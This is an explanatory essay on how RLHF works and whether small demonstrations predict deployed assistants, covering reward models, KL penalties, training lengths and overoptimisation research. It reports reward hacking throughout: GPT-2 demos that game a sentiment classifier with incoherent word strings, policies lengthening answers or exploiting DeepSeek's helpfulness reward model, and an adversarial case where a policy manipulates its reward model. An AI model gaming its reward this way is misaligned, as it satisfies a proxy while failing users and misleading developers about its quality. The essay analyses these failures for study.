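# From small RLHF demonstrations to deployed assistants: what training length, reward-model quality and scale change

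## How RLHF works and why a small demonstration may mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer. People compare a limited number of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the second model's scores. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and most chat assistants today are trained with some version of it. Researchers and hobbyists also run it on very small models, sometimes in an afternoon, to show what it does or how it goes wrong. Many readers dismiss these small demonstrations, arguing that a company training a real assistant does something very different. That objection is hard to assess without understanding the method in some detail.

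### Example answers and preference pairs

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example answers, which makes it a usable but rough assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, explains that developers go beyond SFT because good example answers are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

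Developers collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer somebody preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset, in which two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's.

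The label records that choice but not the reason for it. The person may have known the right name, liked the caution, or just favoured the fuller reply. A model trained on thousands of such labels can learn any of these patterns, including ones nobody intended.

### The reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives each answer a single number where it used to predict a token. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss on one labelled pair, which training tries to make small, is

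loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the Zuma answer 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.5. The difference is −1, so the formula gives the actual choice a probability of about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Once training puts the Ramaphosa answer one point ahead, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With a three-point lead, they are 0.95 and 0.05. The corrections shrink as the lead grows, so most of the adjustment goes to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

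The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning an open model into an assistant, one reward model gave the *rejected* answers in one dataset an average score of 12.08 and the *preferred* answers in another an average of −4.23. A chart of rising reward, the usual evidence in a small demonstration, therefore shows improvement only by the reward model's own standard.

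### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage, the language model becomes the policy, which is a distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the basic version, no person looks at these answers during this stage.

With nothing else in place, the text falls apart. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that applied this method to GPT-2, expected incoherent text from unconstrained training, and so they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty is now standard, and it gives the objective

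expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's answers have moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, then average over the policy's own answers. An answer that has become twenty times as likely contributes about 3 nats. If β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.6 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores better than the alternatives by more than that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which leaves less freedom to increase reward.

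Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the answers coherent.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(reward/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as often at β = 0.2. The reward and β therefore set the policy that training moves toward, and how close it gets depends on the length of the run. In a test where they could estimate the best policy, Ziegler and colleagues found a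 significant gap between it and the trained policy after 2 million sampled continuations. More training largely closed that gap.

Most RLHF updates use one of two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra component, called the critic, to predict the score an answer will receive. A token's advantage is how much better the result was than the critic predicted, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. PPO also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion (commonly 20%) since the policy produced the batch, moving it further in the same direction brings no additional gain. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that clipping does not put a hard limit on how far the policy moves, let alone on how far it drifts over many batches.

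Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the answer that scored 6 more likely, makes those that scored 1 and 2 less likely, and leaves the one that scored 3 about as likely as before. The standard version then divides by the spread of the group's scores and clips as PPO does. Details such as group size can matter a good deal. Rane and colleagues could sample only two answers per prompt. With two answers, dividing by the spread removes nearly all information about the size of the gap between them, so a very narrow win counts about as much as a clear one.

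### Teaching GPT-2 to like films

The best-known small demonstration is *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to train them. It starts with the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and has already had some further training on IMDB film reviews. The model receives the first few tokens of a real review and continues it for up to about fifteen more.

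The reward comes from a classifier trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Its score for "positive" is 2.56 on "this movie was really good!!" and −2.73 when "bad" replaces "good". PPO then trains the language model to increase this reward, with a KL penalty whose coefficient β starts at 0.2. Hugging Face's released version ran for 100 steps of 256 continuations each, or 25,600 in total. The tutorial's settings give a slightly shorter run of 79 batches, which takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

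The training worked, raising the average reward on sixteen sample openings from 0.16 to 1.69. After an opening that begins "I love John's work but", the original model continued with something about having to write language and scored −1.90, while the trained model recommended the film and scored 4.16. Hugging Face notes that the policy has probably not reached its target KL divergence by the end, and that reaching it would take a longer run or a higher starting β.

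The only human judgement in this experiment comes from the labels on old film reviews. Nobody compared answers, so calling it RLHF is a stretch, although the reinforcement learning is the same. Ziegler and colleagues, whose settings the tutorial mostly borrows, trained one 774-million-parameter GPT-2 against a sentiment classifier and another against a reward model fitted to 5,000 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the second model's output in 77% of contexts. Their runs used 2 million continuations, roughly eighty times as many as the tutorial's, so an experiment with a small model and task can still be fairly long.

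Small demonstrations like the tutorial can also show how RLHF fails. In an August 2025 blog post, djdumpling described training GPT-2 models on the prompt "This movie was really". Most runs rewarded text that a classifier rated as negative. With a loosened KL penalty and runs of up to 300 rounds, the top-scoring texts reached 0.99 out of 1 by packing in words like "bad", "awful" and "terrible" at the expense of coherence. An earlier run that rewarded positive sentiment had collapsed altogether, and a string of "good one good to good" with no sentence in it scored 0.95. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the experimenter wanted.

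### The argument against small demonstrations

Does any of this bear on the assistants people use? The case that it does not runs as follows.

1. Production runs are much longer than those of small demonstrations.
2. Production reward models are much better.
3. These differences change the outcome in kind, and not only in degree.

Therefore small demonstrations are weak evidence about deployed assistants.

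People who run small experiments often concede much of this themselves. Rane and colleagues close their paper with a table that sets their study beside common larger-scale practice. They had a 1-billion-parameter model, 500 optimisation steps, and a reward model that picked the preferred answer in 60 to 61% of pairs, where a coin would manage 50%. They recommend repeating the work at about 1, 3 and 7 to 8 billion parameters before anyone extrapolates to very large models. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits its finding to a 3-billion-parameter model and 60 GRPO steps, and names longer training as the most obvious way the result could change. (That study used a rule-checked reward, meaning a test of correctness with no learned reward model.)

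The general trend in run length supports the argument. Lambert describes a move towards more optimisation steps, more algorithms and more varied data, with leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude going through many rounds by 2026. But this trend covers all training after pretraining, and RLHF is only one part of that. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". The stage that trains against a learned reward model can be short even when post-training as a whole is long. For example, *Rufus-Air* shipped the policy from iteration 29 of that stage.

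The premise about reward models has some direct support. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, compared reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters with the rest of the RLHF recipe unchanged. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer length stayed much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter one. If a demonstration's main result is that answers get longer, a better reward model might not have produced it.

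The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because the other two premises are only that the settings differ. If they differ in degree, a small experiment would show the right effect at the wrong size, but if they differ in kind, the effect would vanish or reverse at production scale, or something would appear there that the small experiment could not have shown. A difference in kind is worth taking seriously for very small models. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reproducible failures of standard PPO in models of 70 to 500 million parameters, a range that includes the tutorial's GPT-2, and notes that most RLHF development has used models of 1.3 to 175 billion. Mistakes in the set-up could also make a demonstration misleading. *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans* blames bugs for making one published RLHF set-up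 unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking.

People usually make this argument when a small experiment has found something alarming. If the argument holds, a small experiment that found no problems is equally weak evidence that a deployed assistant has none.

The first two premises are also in tension. Longer training gives the policy more opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's flaws, and past some point the real quality of the answers can fall while the score still rises. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, wrote that "you can't even run RLHF for too long" before the model learns to game the reward model. A better reward model, however, has fewer flaws to exploit. Moving from the film-review experiment to a production run both lengthens training and improves the reward model, and these changes have opposite effects on reward hacking.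 The premises therefore do not settle whether a demonstration full of reward hacking overstates the problem in deployed assistants, because its reward was crude, or understates it, because its run was short.

Training length and reward-model quality also interact. A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, and as the policy moves away from that model, it produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The same reward model can thus be good enough for a short run and too poor for a long one. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model as the policy changed, which seemed to matter for summarising articles but made no clear difference for writing in a cheerful style. *Rufus-Air* instead puts RLHF last in its sequence of training stages, so that the policy spends less time optimising a reward it can game.

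## How long RLHF runs last, and what a training step is

Step counts are hard to compare across RLHF runs because developers define a step differently, and several of the longest published runs do not train against human preferences at all. These problems affect the first premise in the case against small demonstrations, which is that production runs are much longer. The usual evidence for that premise is that a commercial model trains for thousands of steps and a tutorial model for a hundred or so.

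### Four measures of length

After the policy has written each batch of answers, the training software updates its weights either once on the whole batch or several times on smaller pieces of it. The length of a run can therefore mean any of these:

- the number of sampling rounds, or fresh batches of answers;
- the number of weight updates;
- the number of answers scored;
- the KL divergence reached by the end.

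The word "step" can refer to a sampling round or to a weight update. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) continued the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Each step in that study is a round of 48 prompts with 16 answers each, followed by two updates, so one stage of 2,604 steps included 5,208 updates on 2 million answers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 models, counts each update as a step and makes sixteen per round. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA made one update per round, so both definitions give the same number of steps.

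The number of rounds and the number of answers in each round affect reward hacking differently. Suppose a reward model overrates some odd phrase, and the policy uses that phrase in one answer out of a thousand. A round of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing the phrase, while a round of 8,192 contains it about eight times on average. Larger rounds therefore make training more likely to encounter the flaw early. More rounds let the phrase become more common, because each one samples from a policy that already uses it slightly more often.

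The argument is about how hard training has pushed the policy, and KL divergence comes closest to measuring that. It can't be worked out from a recipe's penalty coefficient β alone, because it also depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the run. Published runs are much easier to compare by their number of rounds, updates and answers.

### InstructGPT: 500 rounds or 4,000 updates

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It measured the runs in episodes, where one episode is one answer to one prompt. Every model, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, trained on 256,000 episodes. OpenAI sampled them in batches of 512, split each batch into eight minibatches of 64, and used each minibatch once:

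256,000 ÷ 512 = 500 sampling rounds

500 × 8 = 4,000 weight updates.

The run lasted either 500 or 4,000 steps, depending on how a step is defined. The episodes drew on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy answered each prompt roughly eight times.

InstructGPT used ten times as many answers in training as the Hugging Face film-review tutorial, and five times as many rounds. That gap is smaller than "production scale" suggests. It is wider when measured in text, because InstructGPT's answers could run to 1,000 tokens and the tutorial's stopped at about fifteen. The GPT-2 runs by Ziegler and colleagues, at 2 million continuations, were nearly eight times as long as InstructGPT's by number of answers.

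OpenAI also mixed ordinary pretraining text into every InstructGPT update, which most demonstrations don't do. It did this because its first RLHF models got worse at public tests such as reading comprehension, and it used eight times as many pretraining examples as episodes. Each update therefore trained the model both to score well on the reward model and to keep predicting normal text. A demonstration without the pretraining text has one less restraint, so its policy may drift further in the same number of updates.

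OpenAI also tried running the 1.3-billion-parameter model past 256,000 episodes, which did not help.

### DeepSeek-R1: a long run on rules and a short one on preferences

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the most useful published case because DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward and explained why it treated them differently.

The long run produced R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipping supervised fine-tuning. Each step updated the model on 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that came to 5.3 million answers, about 21 times InstructGPT's total. But DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into sixteen minibatches, so there were only 650 sampling rounds. R1-Zero's run was therefore 1.3 times as long as InstructGPT's measured in sampling rounds, 2.6 times as long in updates, and about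 21 times as long in answers.

The size of a step also changed during the run. From about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both performance and answer length jumped. The limit on how much an update could change a token's probability also differed between R1 and InstructGPT. OpenAI used the common clipping limit of 0.2, which allows a 20% rise. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set the limit at 10, which allows an elevenfold rise. It had found that a low limit cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

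The KL penalty was loose as well. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed but set no fixed limit on the total change. If an answer became twenty times as likely during one 400-step period and twenty times as likely again during the next, it would be 400 times as likely as at the start, but the penalty would reflect only the latest factor of twenty.

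R1-Zero was trained with rule-based rewards, not RLHF. The rules checked whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests, and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Its score on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

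R1-Zero reasoned well but was a poor assistant, with answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards, with an added reward for keeping to one language;
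3. supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems;
4. a second run of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those 1,700 steps, explaining that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking".

To build the helpfulness reward model for those 400 steps, DeepSeek took questions that needed no elaborate reasoning and had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two answers to each. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that position would not sway the result. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and ensured that preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs for training. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, plus an output for the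 score, and it scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

DeepSeek trained the second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labeled safe or unsafe. The model learned to classify each answer individually, and its input did include the reasoning. The preferences used to train R1 for helpfulness came from another language model, but the training still counts as RLHF in the broad sense now common.

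The helpfulness model was far better than anything in a small demonstration, yet DeepSeek reports that a policy still learned to exploit it. DeepSeek's evidence is a plot of one training run in which the reward trends upwards while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, declines. This evidence is a little weaker than the label "reward hacking" implies, because the helpfulness model never judged programming contests. The decline shows that training on its scores damaged a different skill, not that people would have liked the model's ordinary answers less. That damage is still reason enough for a company selling a reasoning model to stop training.

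At 512 answers a step, R1's 400 steps of preference training would come to about 205,000 answers, fewer than InstructGPT's 256,000. This assumes that DeepSeek kept its earlier batch size, which is likely because it reports carrying over most settings and names a lower sampling temperature as the main change. The number of answers scored on learned preferences was lower still, because some of the 205,000 were to reasoning problems with rule-checked rewards. If DeepSeek also kept sampling 8,192 answers at a time, the 400 steps took 25 rounds of sampling. R1 has nearly four times as many parameters as the largest InstructGPT model and came out three years later, but its training against learned preferences was shorter by every count.

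Those few steps may have changed the assistant considerably. Over the whole 1,700-step stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a language model judges open-ended answers. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The earlier reinforcement learning on rule-checked rewards had raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but added less than six points on AlpacaEval and lost almost four on ArenaHard. DeepSeek did not publish scores from just before it introduced the preference rewards, so we can't tell how much of the later gain came from the last 400 steps. Still, the pattern suggests that a short run against preferences can change how an assistant answers more than a much longer run against rules.

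R1's Codeforces rating also rose during this final stage, from 1,746 to 2,029. DeepSeek seems to have stopped training before any harm the preference rewards did to R1's programming outweighed the gains.

### Other published recipes

Open-model developers have published a few more figures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* and its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), both describe a separate RLHF stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers a family of fully open models from the research institute Ai2, describes reinforcement learning that combines rule-checked rewards with scores from a language-model judge. The table lists these figures alongside those for the runs already described. A dash marks a count that cannot be calculated from the reported length.

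| Run | Source of reward | Reported length | Sampling rounds | Weight updates | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review GPT-2 (tutorial) | sentiment classifier | 100 steps | 100 | — | 25,600 |
| InstructGPT | learned preferences | 256,000 episodes | 500 | 4,000 | 256,000 |
| R1-Zero | rules | 10,400 steps | 650 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| R1, end of final stage | learned preferences and rules | 400 steps | about 25 | 400 | about 205,000 |
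| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 8B | learned preferences | 800 steps | 800 | 800 | 0.8 or 1.6 million |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 14B | learned preferences | 900 steps | 900 | 900 | 0.9 or 1.8 million |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | learned preferences | about 30 steps | about 30 | about 30 | about 61,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B, one stage | rules | 2,604 steps | 2,604 | 5,208 | 2 million |
| *Olmo 3*, extended run | rules and a judge model | 2,300 steps | — | — | — |

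*Nemotron-Cascade* gives a batch size of 128 prompts in the main text and 256 in the appendix, so the table lists two totals for each model. With either batch size, this is the longest preference run in the table by number of answers, and NVIDIA used no KL penalty. It was also longer than the same 8-billion-parameter model's training on mathematics (500 steps) and on code (90 steps), so the preference stage is not always the shortest.

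NVIDIA could not train for that long at first. In early experiments with a weaker, 7-billion-parameter reward model, training collapsed, and the best version of the policy before the collapse came at step 350. The software was averaging the loss over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long answers more weight. Averaging within each answer first moved the best version to step 550. NVIDIA then kept every reward between −1 and 1, so that one extreme score could not dominate an update, and the best version came at step 950.

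From step 550 to step 950, the model's ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-corrected score, which discounts features such as length and formatting, fell from 46.6 to 45.8. These are single runs and the differences are small, but they suggest that the last 400 steps mostly improved the style of the answers. NVIDIA found the stabilising measures unnecessary with its final, much larger reward model.

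For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA cut the RLHF stage to around 30 steps of 2,048 answers each and brought back a KL penalty, to protect the model's other abilities. This stage of a modern 30-billion-parameter assistant has fewer steps than the film-review tutorial but uses a bit more than twice as many answers. *Rufus-Air* looks similar, since its developers shipped the policy from iteration 29.

Preferences had already influenced the model before those 30 steps. NVIDIA had trained a separate copy with RLHF and used it as one of three teachers. The main model wrote answers, and each update made a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Some of the effects of RLHF therefore reached the final model through imitation, which a count of its RLHF steps leaves out. Much of its fine-tuning data also came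 from other companies' finished assistants. The same must be true of many recent models, so a short final stage may follow a good deal of earlier preference training.

NVIDIA's figures also show that the gains from more RLHF steps can shrink quickly. In a comparison that started from the same initial model, 100 steps of RLHF raised its score on the creative-writing part of a newer ArenaHard test from 40.6 to 68.6. Another 60 steps added only 2.6 points, and the score on the test's hard prompts fell from 81.7 to 80.7.

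*Olmo 3* instead uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for at most one pass through 200,000 pairs, and notes that stopping early matters for good results. For the first release, it then ran 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 later extended this to 2,300 steps and stopped because it ran out of computing power, although performance was still improving. DeepSeek, by contrast, limited its preference steps because the reward was becoming unreliable.

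Premise 1 therefore needs narrowing. Production runs against learned preferences usually involve more answers than a tutorial run, between 2 and 70 times as many in this table. They do not always involve more rounds, and they can be shorter than a long academic experiment. Some runs last many thousands of updates, but R1-Zero's 10,400 steps are not evidence that anyone trains an assistant against a reward model for that long.

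None of these runs belongs to a current version of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The only closed commercial model in the table is InstructGPT, whose recipe dates from 2022. Today's leading assistants may go through far longer preference training, but these figures don't show it.

### Can RLHF run for long?

Much of this record fits Andrej Karpathy's August 2024 remark that RLHF cannot run for too long before the model games the reward model. In a passage Willison reproduced, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it gives high scores to the kind of answers raters tend to like, which is only a stand-in for solving the user's problem. He contrasted this with games, where winning is an objective reward, and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown that kind of reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at production scale.

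Five months later DeepSeek released R1, whose training matched the distinction Karpathy had drawn. DeepSeek trained for thousands of steps where a rule could check the answer, but stopped after 400 where only a learned model could judge it. It writes that tasks without a reliable reward got reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps". R1-Zero made part of Karpathy's remark out of date by showing that long runs on real rewards work for mathematics and code. His harder examples, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, remained a problem for DeepSeek, which named writing as a task where a reliable reward is hard to build.

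No single step count can mark the point where RLHF goes wrong, though, because that point evidently depends on the reward model, the size of the updates and the constraints on them. The preference runs in the table range from about 30 updates to 4,000, and from 61,000 answers to as many as 1.8 million. NVIDIA nearly tripled the usable length of a run without changing the reward model.

Karpathy's remark also complicates the objection that small experiments run too long. If developers keep preference training short because they have seen policies exploit the reward, a demonstration that runs until the text becomes incoherent will exaggerate the damage in a released assistant, but it may still show the problem that made the developers stop.

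## How further training against a reward model can make answers worse

DeepSeek stopped R1's preference training after 400 steps because it had seen the reward rise while the model's programming got worse. Researchers call this kind of divergence overoptimisation. Training optimises a proxy reward, which stands in for a better measure of quality called the gold reward. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls this the recurring pattern of RLHF runs.

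Overoptimisation often involves reward hacking, but a policy can exploit a flaw in the reward without its real quality falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a score for well-matched reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording. The system identified defects no more precisely than before, but the source reports no decline either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition, used by some researchers, that reserves "reward hacking" for cases where optimising the proxy lowers the true reward. Under that definition, reward hacking and overoptimisation are nearly equivalent.

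Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward no longer matches what users want. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model can therefore reveal overfitting but miss overoptimisation.

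Training can also become unstable, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a separate concern from reward hacking. Badly scaled updates can break a policy however good the reward is. Instability was at least partly responsible for NVIDIA's early collapses in *Nemotron-Cascade*, because averaging the loss differently delayed them with the same reward model. When a small demonstration ends in gibberish, the reward score helps to show whether instability or reward hacking caused it. The film-review policy that wrote "good one good to good" still scored 0.95 out of 1, so its reward was clearly at fault.

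### A reward model in place of people

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need a great many judgements, taken at many points in many runs. Buying them all from people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding study of the subject, used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment then went as follows:

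1. A policy, already fine-tuned on example answers, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer to which it gave the higher score.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

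They optimised against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

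One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Results for a single prompt vary a lot, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

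Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, but also tried one with 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This gives no sign that a bigger policy exploits the same reward model sooner, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

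### Two laws for the rise and fall

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the starting policy might give by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer at rank u wins only if the other n − 1 draws rank below it, so best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers gives

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

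where log is the natural logarithm. This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as an upper bound.

Gao and colleagues describe their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the gold reward fitted these two formulas:

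best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Both are fitted to each set of runs, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

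Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and substituting this into the formula gives a height of β times d.

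The coefficients in these examples are invented. For best-of-n, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which requires drawing about 147 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, let α be 0.6 and β be 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1.01 when d = 4.06 (16.4 nats) and falls to 0.64 by 64 nats.

 In the reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to the length of the run. If x is the distance as a fraction of the distance at the peak, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

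gold reward = peak height × x(1 − log x).

A run that stops at half the peak distance therefore gets 85% of the best gain, while one that continues to twice the peak distance keeps only 61%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late, which fits the caution in DeepSeek's recipe.

The peak's position is also very sensitive to β. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48. Gao and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across proxy reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A modestly better reward model may therefore allow a much longer run, and the length at which answers start to get worse in a small demonstration is a poor guide to the safe length of a production run.

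Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. KL divergence is therefore a fair way to compare optimisation pressure only between runs that use the same method. A policy can drift without affecting either proxy or gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the two methods look much more alike, although gold reward peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning.

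### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

An imperfect reward does not always make answers worse. For instance, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses this example to argue that the damage depends on how the errors relate to the answers that training favours. It also cites work describing other ways answer quality can change as training continues, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

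Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that separates four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the proxy equals quality plus random noise, so a high score partly reflects luck.
- Extremal: the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where the link between score and quality weakens.
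- Causal: the reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

Normally distributed noise in the reward model's scores cannot cause the fall in quality. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and have equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for half of its lead on average. If the noise has three times that variance, the answer is expected to be half a point better. More noise makes the gain smaller, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

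If the noise includes occasional enormous errors, though, the highest scores come almost entirely from those errors, so the winning answers are no better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such heavy-tailed errors a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, even under a KL penalty. However, the errors they measured in existing reward models looked light-tailed, meaning that huge errors were too rare for this to happen. Independent noise of either kind does not explain how answers could become worse than they were at the start.

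Further training makes answers worse only if the reward model's errors favour bad answers, at least in the region that training moves towards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. The reward model mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so it scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

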